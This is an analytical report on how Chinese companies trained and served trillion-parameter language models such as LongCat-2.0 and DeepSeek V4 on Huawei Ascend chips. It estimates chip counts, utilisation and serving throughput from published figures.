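| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, June 2026) | 1.6 trillion | Chinese chips, probably Ascend | Chinese chips, probably Ascend | Chinese chips, probably Ascend |
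| LongCat-2.5 (Meituan, November 2026) | 1.6 trillion | Chinese chips | Chinese chips | Chinese chips |

### Huawei's success and DeepSeek's failure

Huawei trained an early language model, PanGu-α, on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips and published it in April 2021. In 2023 the speech-technology company iFlytek began working with Huawei to train its Spark models on Ascends, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Huawei assigned several hundred people to the project, a level of help few customers could expect, and at the peak more than a thousand engineers were working at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei.

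In May 2025, *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, Huawei, 2025) described how Huawei trained a much larger model of its own, with 718 billion total and 39 billion active parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. These were apparently 910Bs, the older chip for which the team ran its simulations.

To suit the model to the hardware, the engineers simulated about 10,000 combinations of depth, width and number of experts, and chose the one with the best predicted speed in training and serving. The model has 61 layers, with 256 routed experts in each MoE layer, and represents each token with 7,680 numbers, compared with 7,168 in DeepSeek's large models. Wider layers suit Ascend chips because they do more arithmetic for each byte moved, and the chips have a lot of arithmetic capacity for their bandwidth.

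The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, and Huawei reports an MFU of 30.0%. At that speed, processing DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 117 days. A cluster of this size could train a large model, but slowly by the standards of a leading laboratory.

The finished Pangu model performed about as well as DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, according to Huawei's published scores. Pangu scored 81.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while R1 scored 79.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, Pangu scored 75.3% and R1 71.5%. R1 was slightly ahead in programming, with 65.9% to Pangu's 64.3%. Pangu shows that Ascend chips could handle both pretraining and post-training of a competitive model by early 2025, though Huawei's own engineers ran the training and the model had fewer than a trillion parameters.

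DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips for R2, the planned successor to R1, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, and Huawei had sent a team of engineers to its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on serving. The newspaper's sources considered persistent technical problems the main reason that DeepSeek missed a planned release in May. People in the industry told the paper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links between chips and weaker software.

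This account comes from unnamed sources, and "training" could mean either pretraining or the reinforcement learning that had turned V3 into R1. It doesn't contradict the Pangu result, because Huawei had designed a model for its own chips and could rewrite any part of the software, while DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia hardware and was in a hurry.

### The hardware behind DeepSeek-V4

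DeepSeek trained V4, released in April 2026, with Nvidia hardware and CUDA, and then adapted it to Ascend and other Chinese chips for serving, according to press reports cited by 数智前线. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, also writes that V4-Pro used Chinese chips only for inference. Some people had assumed that V4 was also trained on Ascend chips because Huawei supported the model when it was released.

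None of these reports identifies the Nvidia chips or gives their number. The chips that Chinese customers bought legally would have been enough. At the average speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, pretraining V4-Pro would take about 330,000 chip-days on H800s, or 33 days on 10,000 of them. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s. DeepSeek may have used better chips, but the size of the run is not evidence that it did.

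The number format is another reason to doubt that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Ascends. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The 910C, the best Ascend available in quantity before V4's release, can't do arithmetic in that format, so DeepSeek would have had to give up one of its main ways of saving chip time.

*SLAI T-Rex* describes how other engineers have since post-trained the finished V4-Pro on Huawei hardware. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's statement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs was enough to adjust all of the model's parameters. Doing so tests memory and communication at this scale, but the engineers started from a model that could already write and reason, and such a run can be far shorter than pretraining.

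### LongCat-2.0

Meituan opened a preview of LongCat-2.0 for testing on 24 April 2026, the day V4 came out, according to GMT8 Press' *Meituan's trillion-level parameter large model open testing* (2026). The main pretraining had therefore probably finished by then. Meituan announced the full model on 30 June and released its parameters for free commercial use on 6 July, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026).

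数智前线 reports that the team at Meituan, a food-delivery company, had worked with Chinese chips since 2023 and that Meituan was one of the largest internet customers for Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan was close to Huawei and wanted a secure supply of chips. DeepSeek, by contrast, gave priority to keeping up with the leading models, which was easier with the Nvidia chips and software it already had.

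The number of active parameters varies from token to token. Besides ordinary experts, the router can choose "zero-computation experts", which return their input unchanged, so an easy token takes less arithmetic than a hard one. Meituan gives a range of 33 to 56 billion, with an average of about 48 billion. Another 135 billion parameters form a lookup table for sequences of up to five tokens, and using the table takes almost no arithmetic. According to *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, Meituan had found that adding the same number of parameters to the experts brought hardly any improvement.

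Meituan pretrained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators for more than a month, using over 35 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Meituan's Chinese announcement says more than 30 trillion tokens, which would reduce the computation by about a seventh. The company says it also used domestic hardware for post-training and large-scale serving.

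Meituan also reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, and that training corrected any jumps in the prediction error. Some faults must still have occurred, since Meta's 16,000 GPUs had about eight a day when it trained Llama 3.1, and 50,000 chips of the same reliability would have about 24. According to the announcement, Meituan cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% with automatic recovery, better handling of communication errors and software that could continue with fewer or more chips. It did not publish the starting rate.

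A faulty chip may return slightly wrong numbers without stopping, which can do more harm than a breakdown. These errors are hard to detect because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding then changes the last digits. According to the summary in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), Meituan's engineers rewrote basic operations so that the same inputs always produce exactly the same bits, partly by fixing the order of addition. They could then repeat a calculation and treat any difference as a fault. Many such tools are available ready-made on Nvidia systems, but 数智前线 describes Meituan's work as building the software almost from nothing, for chips with less memory and bandwidth.

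### How good is the model?

The table compares LongCat-2.0 with American models available in June 2026. The results come from Meituan, as reported by The Decoder and Tabbit.

| Test | Subject | LongCat-2.0 | Compared with American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Difficult software repairs | 59.5 | Above GPT-5.5 (58.6) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (54.2), below Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Repairs in several programming languages | 77.3 | Above GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, below Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
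| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 90.0 | Below GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 88.9 | Below GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad mathematics | 81.8 | Below GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The model is strongest in programming, where it leads GPT-5.5 by less than one point on SWE-bench Pro. According to xyzlabs, developers generally thought it worked about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, but less well than Opus 4.8. They also ranked it below GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, for programming.

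Before the launch, developers used LongCat-2.0 for free on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It was listed as "Owl Alpha", and they did not know who had made it. By the end of June it was among the three most used models there, which shows that developers found it useful, but not that they would have paid for it.

The scores are mainly evidence that the chips' calculations were reliable, since a run with frequent undetected errors would be unlikely to produce a model this good. They cannot show which chips were used or how much the chips slowed the work.

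### Whose chips did Meituan use?

Meituan refers only to "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large machines built from chips designed for AI, and has not named the manufacturer. The best clue is in its own posts, where Shen found that the company credited the Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL) with making training more stable. HCCL handles the data traffic between Ascend chips, as a similar Nvidia library does for GPUs. 数智前线 also reports, apparently from its own sources, that the whole job ran on a cluster of 50,000 Ascends.

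The layout of the cluster suggests that Meituan used Huawei's Ascend 910C. According to Tabbit, each of Meituan's supernodes has up to 48 machines, joined by a fast internal network. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 48 servers, each with eight 910Cs. The timing also fits, because the 950DT was not yet on sale when Meituan opened the preview, and the 950PR had only just appeared.

If Meituan did use 910Cs, many of them probably contained foreign dies and memory, so the run does not show that Chinese factories could supply another cluster like it.

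Outsiders can download the model and test its abilities, but they can't tell from its parameters which chips it was trained on. Three Chinese chip designers, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX, confirmed after the release that their hardware supports running the model, which is separate from training it. Meituan's claim covers only the training of this model, so the company may have used Nvidia chips for earlier experiments or for preparing data.

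### Do Meituan's figures add up?

Meituan's launch-day model card gave the length of pretraining as "millions of accelerator-hours", but the real total must be in the tens of millions. Two million accelerator-hours would last only 40 hours on 50,000 chips, and each chip would have to perform about 1,400 trillion useful operations per second, nearly twice the 910C's peak. In 30 days, a cluster of that size accumulates 36 million accelerator-hours, or 1.5 million accelerator-days. Two million accelerator-days, or 48 million hours, would take 40 days on the same cluster, which agrees with "more than a month".

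Over two million accelerator-days, the run's estimated 10²⁵ FLOP come to about 58 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip.

Meituan's announcement allows a second calculation, because it gives a steady rate of more than a trillion tokens a day:

10¹² × 6 × 48 × 10⁹ ÷ (86,400 × 50,000) ≈ 67 trillion FLOP/s per chip

The two results are close, so the number of chips, the duration and the daily rate are consistent with one another. But 67 trillion operations per second is only 9% of the 910C's 16-bit peak of 752 trillion. xyzlabs cites an MFU of over 30%, which would require more than about 226 trillion.

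Interruptions cannot explain the gap. They might account for the difference between 58 and 67 trillion, but the 67 trillion figure is for days when training ran steadily.

Meituan may have counted dies instead of chips. A 910C consists of two logic dies, each with 64 gigabytes of memory and half the chip's speed. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* cites a paper on Meituan's training software that gives about 60 gigabytes of memory per accelerator, much closer to a die's 64 than to a whole chip's 128. If Meituan counted dies, the cluster would contain about 25,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 65 CloudMatrix machines. But Huawei counts whole chips in the name CloudMatrix 384, and the figure in Chinese reports is 50,000 "cards".

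Counting dies raises the utilisation to about 18%, which is still well short of 30%. Huawei's Pangu run suggests where the rest may come from. Its 6,000 chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second with 39 billion active parameters:

1.46 × 10⁶ × 6 × 39 × 10⁹ ÷ 6,000 ≈ 57 trillion FLOP/s per chip

That is almost the same as Meituan's figure. A 910B is roughly as fast as one 910C die, so the simple estimate puts Pangu's utilisation at about 15%, while Huawei reports 30.0%. Huawei must have either counted work that the estimate leaves out, such as the arithmetic of attention, or divided by a lower peak.

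| Run and unit | Useful FLOP/s per unit | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0, if the units are whole 910Cs | 58–67 trillion | 8–9% |
| LongCat-2.0, if the units are single dies | 58–67 trillion | 15–18% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, if the units are 910Bs | 57 trillion | about 15% |

If Meituan counts individual dies rather than whole chips and calculates MFU as Huawei does, 67 trillion operations per second corresponds to an MFU of about 35%, and all the published figures agree, including the one from xyzlabs. This is the most likely explanation, though it is an inference from secondhand details. If Meituan used 50,000 whole 910Cs, it got about half as much computing performance from each die as Huawei did with Pangu.

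Either way, the run needed many more chips than it would have on Nvidia hardware. Each of DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second when training V3, as much as 2.5 Ascend 910Cs in Meituan's cluster if the company counted dies, or five if it counted chips. Some of the H800's advantage came from 8-bit arithmetic.

### What has followed

Meituan released LongCat-2.5 on 2 November 2026. Like LongCat-2.0, it has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Meituan says it was trained entirely on Chinese hardware. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) reports that the model can process images as well as text. Between pretraining and post-training, Meituan trained it on several trillion tokens from texts of up to a million tokens each, compared with hundreds of billions for LongCat-2.0.

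Meituan and its chip supplier also rearranged the training so that most traffic stayed within each supernode. In a test of fine-tuning on long texts, each chip processed 86% more than with simple data parallelism. The test is weak evidence about the speed of pretraining, because Meituan had never relied on data parallelism alone for pretraining.

On several common tests, Meituan reports that the new model scores between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released in May and July. On some of them, it reports a lead over Opus 5. If independent tests confirm this, a model trained on Chinese chips was about four months behind an American one, although Opus is not Anthropic's largest series.

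LongCat-2.5 is weaker evidence that Meituan can repeat a complete pretraining run. Meituan built it on LongCat-2.0, and the models' identical size suggests that the company continued training the old one. If so, each additional trillion tokens would take only about 3% as much arithmetic as the original pretraining, not counting attention.

Other Chinese chips have a shorter record in training. Baidu switched on a cluster of 34,000 Kunlun chips in April 2025 and trained Ernie 5.1 on Kunlun hardware, according to 数智前线, which doesn't give the model's size. Moore Threads used a thousand of its own chips to train a robotics model with 8 billion parameters. An internet company that buys Cambricon chips told 数智前线 that it used them to serve large models, not to train them.

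DeepSeek is preparing to try again. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to deliver training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in November a Chinese financial newspaper cited several industry sources as saying the company would train its next model, V5, on Ascends. DeepSeek has not announced such a plan, and the report does not specify whether the plan covers all of pretraining.

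The chips could suit DeepSeek better than the ones it struggled with in 2025. If Huawei supplies the 950DT, DeepSeek will have faster memory and the 8-bit arithmetic it used for V3. But Huawei expected to deliver the 950DT in volume only around the turn of the year, so a large training run is unlikely to have begun before then. At 15% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed, pretraining a model of V4-Pro's size would take about 750,000 chip-days, or 30 days on 25,000 chips. Those 25,000 chips would be about 8% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

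## How efficiently do Huawei clusters train such models?

Meituan's figures suggest that its chips used only a small part of their peak speed, but do not show why. Two engineering reports from 2026 give more detail. In July, *SLAI T-Rex* described how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute raised MFU from 11.67% to 34.22% while post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on CloudMatrix 384 machines. In November, *TeleChat to Xing4* described how China Telecom pretrained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei took part in both projects, so the results are probably better than an ordinary customer would get.

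### Where the time goes

Before tuning, the Shenzhen team recorded every program the chips ran during one training step. Communication took 52.2% of the running time. The shares below for each kind of calculation are calculated from the team's breakdown of the remaining time.

| What the chips were doing | Share of running time |
|---|---|
| Tensor- and data-parallel traffic | 25% |
| Pipeline traffic, mostly waiting to receive | 19% |
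| Expert traffic | 8% |
| Matrix multiplication | 16% |
| Sparse attention | about 12% |
| Other calculation | about 20% |

Nearly all the arithmetic that MFU counts is matrix multiplication, so a share of 16% is consistent with the starting MFU of 11.67%.

The last row consists mostly of small jobs, such as adding two lists of numbers or converting them to another format. One step ran 206,503 separate calculation programs, and 58% of them finished within 20 microseconds. Format conversion accounted for 40,063. There are so many programs because PyTorch, the framework the model's code is written in, breaks each formula into a chain of small programs. Each program reads its input from the chip's main memory and writes its result back, so the chip moves the same data many times and does little arithmetic in between.

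### How the engineers tripled the speed

A simple way to fit V4-Pro within the 64 gigabytes of memory on each 910C die is to split every layer across about four dies with tensor parallelism. The engineers instead split the attention blocks across only two dies and kept each expert whole on one. This reduced traffic between dies and gave the matrix units larger matrices to process.

The team kept eight pipeline stages but gave each group of dies several short blocks of layers from different parts of the model, instead of one long block. Later groups receive their first work sooner and spend less time idle. The team rejected a schedule derived from DeepSeek's work on Nvidia chips, which overlaps expert traffic with calculation but roughly doubles the memory needed for parameters and gradients. The Ascend dies were already using 52 to 55 of their 64 gigabytes at peak. Expert traffic was also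 a small part of the problem, because Huawei's links are fast.

Before a chip can send tokens to their experts, it has to find out how many are going to each one. The engineers used this waiting time to run the shared expert, which every token uses. They also moved the optimiser's data into ordinary server memory, so the chip has room to keep more activations instead of recalculating them. The transfers add little time because, while the chip updates one portion of the parameters, it fetches the data for the next portion and sends back the data for the previous one.

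The team then built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to help rewrite many of the kernels, the programs that run on the accelerator. The agent edits a kernel, checks that the results are still correct, times it on a real Ascend, and keeps the change only if the kernel becomes at least 2% faster. In sparse attention, neighbouring tokens select almost exactly the same earlier tokens, but the original kernel fetched them again for each token. Processing several neighbouring tokens together made the backward pass of sparse attention 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast.

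Merging chains of small programs helped more than the faster backward pass of sparse attention, which saved roughly 3% of all calculation time. Across the seven chains the team lists, merging saved 6.7 seconds, or about a sixth. For example, it cut one function inside the experts from 5,376 program runs and 1.48 seconds per step to 896 runs and 0.17 seconds. Calculation took less than half of the running time to begin with, so these savings explain only a small part of a threefold gain. Most of the gain must have come from less communication, waiting and recomputation.

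### What the test covered

The 34.22% figure applies to post-training on a small dataset. The final stage used about 8,900 cleaned examples from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. V4-Pro's average score on four tests in that field rose from 70.2% to 77.3%, so the model did learn. But pretraining runs for weeks on a much larger cluster, where faults and slow links are more likely to delay the work.

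The stability test was shorter still and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model from the same family. It completed 800 steps without a skipped step or an invalid number, on 128 "NPUs" in eight servers. Each server holds eight 910Cs, so "NPUs" must mean dies here, and the test used 64 chips. It covered at most 840 million tokens, about one forty-thousandth of V4-Pro's pretraining text.

The team trained V4-Pro itself on at least 1,000 910Cs. James points out that the Shenzhen government did not publish the length of the run or a comparison with Nvidia hardware.

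### Designing a model around the chip

China Telecom has more experience pretraining on Ascends. It trained its first TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s and the next generation on up to 8,000 Ascends, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) states that the company then scaled the family to the trillion-parameter range on Ascend clusters. That report appeared in December 2025, half a year before LongCat-2.0. Xing 4 succeeds these models, and its 285-billion-parameter version activates 17 billion parameters per token.

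China Telecom chose wide layers for this model, as Huawei had for Pangu Ultra MoE. Besides its limited memory bandwidth, the 910C is relatively weak in vector work, which means operations on lists of numbers, such as the normalisation that keeps a layer's values within a suitable range. Every layer needs some vector work, routing and data movement, however wide it is. A model with fewer, wider layers therefore spends more of its time on the matrix multiplication that the chip does well. China Telecom compared two designs with the same 256 routed experts per layer:

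| | Deeper design | Wider design (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 45 |
| Width of each expert | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Routed experts per token | 6 | 8 |

Multiplying the number of layers by the expert width gives 92,160 for both designs, so they have about the same number of parameters in their experts. The wider design trained about 10% faster in measurements on a large cluster. It also processed prompts 20% faster and generated answers 11% faster, but those two figures come partly from simulation.

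*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a smaller model, with 72 billion parameters, that Huawei pretrained on about 4,000 Ascends. Huawei again used simulation to choose the model's dimensions. It also divided the 64 routed experts into eight groups, normally placed each group on its own device, and made the router pick one expert from every group, so that each device gets the same amount of work. With an ordinary router and a small batch, the work is almost always uneven. However, the router can no longer pick the eight highest-scoring experts if two of them are in the same group.

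### Training without pipeline stages

China Telecom also removed the pipeline stages from its training system. With four stages and a batch cut into eight pieces, chips are idle for 3 ÷ 11, or 27%, of the time. Now each chip stores a slice of every layer. Before running a layer, the chips collect the slices they are missing from one another, then delete those copies afterwards. No chip has to wait for an earlier stage, but parameters have to be sent between chips for every layer.

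Splitting a copy of the model among chips is practical only over fast links. China Telecom therefore splits each copy among chips in the same SuperPoD and keeps further copies in other SuperPoDs. Parameters travel only within a SuperPoD, and the slower links between SuperPoDs carry only gradients.

The engineers measured the effect on 1,024 NPUs, using texts of 262,144 tokens:

| Configuration | Time per step |
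|---|---|
| Ordinary pipeline | 36.4 s |
| Pipeline with interleaved blocks of layers | 34.2 s |
| No pipeline | 31.8 s |
| No pipeline, improved optimiser | 28.9 s |

Removing the pipeline raised throughput by 14.5% over the ordinary pipeline, but by only about 7.5% over the interleaved one, which resembles the pipeline the Shenzhen team used. The optimiser improved because one chip now does the calculation for each table of parameters, instead of several chips repeating it.

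Two further changes were each tested separately on the 28.9-second version. Keeping the results of slow operations instead of recalculating them reduced the step to 26.9 seconds. Running the backward pass of the sparse-attention indexer straight after each layer, which freed memory earlier, reduced it to 24.5 seconds. The tests do not show how much the two changes would save together.

These are real measurements, whereas the 4.68-fold gain in prompt processing from sparse attention with shared selections came from Huawei's simulator. However, the measurements come from a much smaller cluster than the 8,192-card one used for pretraining, and some problems get worse as clusters grow. Reserving processor cores in the host servers for training raised throughput by 1 to 2% on 512 accelerators and by 5 to 10% on 8,192. A larger cluster is more likely to have at least one late server, and the other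 chips have to wait for it.

The step times are also hard to convert into an MFU comparable with other runs, because at this text length the indexer's scoring of earlier tokens can take more arithmetic than all the multiplications by parameters.

China Telecom is now training trillion-parameter Xing 4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. If it publishes a finished model with details of the run, outsiders will be able to compare the experiences of two large customers, China Telecom and Meituan.

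### CANN and CUDA

Much of this engineering makes up for gaps in CANN, which Huawei first released in 2018 and which Epoch AI considers years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

The chips also require different programming. The 910C follows the SIMD model (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction applies to a whole block of numbers. The programmer decides how to cut the data into blocks, when to move each block between the chip's small internal memories and how to overlap these moves with calculation. CUDA follows the SIMT model (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer writes code for a single thread. Sparse attention is particularly awkward on the 910C because each token needs data from different places in memory.

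Portable code often runs slowly on the 910C. The Shenzhen team's normalisation kernel was written in Triton, a language for writing kernels without controlling every detail of the chip. Rewriting it in AscendC, Huawei's own language, cut its running time from 2,307 to 309 microseconds. Much of the gain came from dividing the work into 48 blocks instead of 4,096.

AscendC kernels take more effort to write. Each has one part for the server's processor and another for the accelerator, and the programmer has to tune them together. AI coding tools help less with AscendC than with CUDA, because language models were trained on much more CUDA code.

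The Ascend 950 also supports SIMT, but Nvidia software will not run fast on it until developers tune the kernels. Kernels already tuned for the 910C will probably need more work for the 950.

The engineering hours are hard to establish, but the teams are large. *SLAI T-Rex* credits 65 people, although some of them worked on the training data. iFlytek's earlier project with Huawei involved more than a thousand engineers at its peak. Nvidia's customers avoid much of this work because fast kernels for common operations already exist for its chips.

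Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's lead to feedback from the leading laboratories, which push its chips to their limits and expose bottlenecks that Nvidia then fixes. Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, and it would help that they often publish their methods. The Shenzhen team, for example, plans to release its optimised kernels. But Epoch AI says Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, which limits the feedback Huawei receives.

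### Similar MFU, different numbers of chips

After tuning, the Shenzhen team's MFU was close to published results for Nvidia's older chips. DeepSeek averaged about 35% of its H800s' 16-bit peak when training V3. Nvidia's engineers later reached 368 trillion useful operations per second per H100 with the same model, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). This is 37% of the H100's 16-bit peak, or 19% of its peak for the 8-bit numbers the run used. They reached 1,233 trillion per GPU on GB300 systems.

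The table applies these speeds to a pretraining run the size of LongCat-2.0's (10²⁵ FLOP) with a 30-day deadline. It assumes each cluster could sustain its speed for the whole run.

| Chip and software | Useful operations per second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, open-source recipe | 88 trillion | 12% | 44,000 |
| Ascend 910C, after tuning | 257 trillion | 34% | 15,000 |
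| Nvidia H100 | 368 trillion | 37% | 10,500 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1,233 trillion | 49% | 3,100 |

The Ascend rows may be too favourable, because engineers calculate MFU in different ways. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which describes the software behind China Telecom's pipeline-free training, includes the arithmetic of attention in its MFU. One of its experiments also uses a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second, rather than the 376 trillion of one 910C die, which gives a higher percentage for the same work. Huawei's reported 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE was about twice what the simple formula gives. If the Shenzhen team's method raises its MFU by the same factor, the tuned cluster would need about 30,000 chips.

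MFU figures often leave out interruptions as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for one pretraining run in steady operation, and 18% when the average includes the slow steps after restarts. Restarts therefore reduced that run's average speed by about a seventh.

Even at the same MFU, it would take 3.3 of Huawei's 910C chips to match one B300, because a 910C has 30% of a B300's peak 16-bit throughput. The ratio in the table is nearly five because the GB300 run also had a higher MFU.

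Because it needs more chips, the Ascend cluster would use more electricity and have more faults. Based on power estimates for CloudMatrix 384 and NVL72 machines, the 15,000 Ascends would draw about 22 megawatts and the 3,100 GB300 chips about 6. If every chip failed as often as those in Meta's Llama 3.1 cluster, the Ascend cluster would have seven or eight faults a day and the Nvidia cluster fewer than two. With the open-source recipe, the Ascend cluster would need about 64 megawatts and have 22 faults a day.

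## Can Chinese chips serve trillion-parameter models at scale?

Chinese chips already serve trillion-parameter models to the public. By August 2025, Huawei's cloud service was running Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, on Ascend chips. Meituan reports that it deploys LongCat-2.0 entirely on the same kind of machines that trained it. With well-tuned software, Huawei's 910C comes close to the performance of Nvidia's H100. It is much less certain that China has enough of these chips to meet its own demand.

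### The 910C against the H100

The most detailed measurements date from June 2025, when Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix machine. They used 96 chips for prefill and 160 for decode, and allowed at most 50 milliseconds per output token, which gives each user about 20 tokens per second. They compared their results with published figures for Nvidia chips, all for texts of about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens where the source gives a length:

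| System | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Decode, tokens/s per chip | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49 ms |
| Nvidia H100, with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 56 ms |
| Nvidia H800, from DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 1,850 | 50 ms |
| Nvidia H800, from DeepSeek's test data | 7,839 | 2,325 | 50 ms |

The 910C reached about nine tenths of the H100's speed in both stages. Both decode results assume the model accepts 70% of the extra tokens it guesses. Huawei's engineers emphasise that the 910C generated more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic, but memory bandwidth matters more in decode. The 910C generated about 610 tokens per terabyte of bandwidth and the H100 about 650, so the two systems used their memory about equally well.

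Producing answers faster greatly reduces throughput. When the engineers cut the time limit to 15 milliseconds per token, output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second per chip.

The 910C doesn't support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so the engineers converted R1 to 8-bit integers. The converted model scored about the same as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, for example, it scored 79.0% and DeepSeek's version scored 78.1%. A missing number format is therefore less of an obstacle to serving a model than to training one.

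*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (xDeepServe Team, Huawei, 2025) describes the commercial service that followed. It reports a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per 910C at about 50 milliseconds per token. In daily operation, Huawei aims for 35 milliseconds per token in most cases and a first token within two seconds. The service also runs Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models, but the paper does not break down its headline speeds by model.

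### Moving DeepSeek-V4 to Ascend

DeepSeek worked with Huawei before releasing V4 on 24 April 2026. Hours later, Huawei announced in an engineers' livestream that all its Ascend SuperPoDs could run the model, as Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In* lists the A2 and A3 product series, which use the 910B and 910C chips, and the new 950 series. DeepSeek warned that V4's throughput would stay limited until 950PR machines shipped in quantity in the second half of the year.

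The software became public in stages. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a release on 30 September in which DeepSeek added Ascend support to six tools that it uses:

- TileLang, an open-source language for writing kernels
- DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication
- FlashMLA, for sparse attention
- DeepEP, for sending tokens to their experts and back
- DeepSelect, for picking the highest-scoring entries in a list
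- TileKernels, a collection of other kernels

All six already had versions for Nvidia chips. Engineers moving a newer model have fewer separate programs, or kernels, to tune because DeepSeek has merged many of them. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), most of that model's layers need only 15 kernels in prefill and 11 in decode.

The attention kernels now leave little room for improvement. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, reports that after an update in late November they reached 425 trillion operations per second in prefill and 372 trillion in decode, or 98.5% and 86.1% of the available arithmetic speed. Both results imply a peak of about 432 trillion. Nvidia's B200 reaches 1,350 and 1,024 trillion with the corresponding kernels, about three times as much, and better software can do little to close that part of the gap.

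### Live traffic in December 2026

On 1 December, DeepSeek published the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950DTs, together with figures from its live service. The system already carries large amounts of user traffic, according to 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026). Faisal notes in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (2026) that the figures cover two hours on a 128-chip machine.

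DeepSeek compared the 950DT with an unnamed rival chip, which 赵 thinks is Nvidia's B200 or GB200 because the code supports only Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950. The table combines figures from 赵, Faisal, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) and 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026).

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Speed for one user when few are connected | 332 tokens/s | 94% |
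| Speed for one user in live service | 138 tokens/s | – |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms for the rival |
| Prefill per chip, not counting cached text | 26,030 tokens/s | 33% |
| Decode per chip | – | 42% |
| Revenue per chip per hour | 117.9 yuan | 37% |

The Ascend 950DT nearly matches the rival for a single user because fixed delays take up much of the time on any chip. As more users join, the rival's greater arithmetic speed and bandwidth make more difference. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* calculates that the 950DT is 7% behind with 8 users and 64% behind with 256.

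The revenue figures allow a rough test of value for money. At recent quotes of about $35,000 for a 950DT, and assuming that the rival costs $40,000 like Nvidia's B300, the Ascend earns about 42% as much per dollar spent on chips. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed, it would earn 74% as much. Either way, a Chinese company that cannot buy Blackwell chips may still find the Ascend worth having:

250,000 yuan ÷ 117.9 yuan per hour ≈ 2,120 hours, or 88 days

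A 950DT would therefore generate revenue equal to its purchase price in about three months. DeepSeek calculated the revenue assuming off-peak prices and 80% utilization, and the three-month estimate excludes the cost of servers, electricity and staff.

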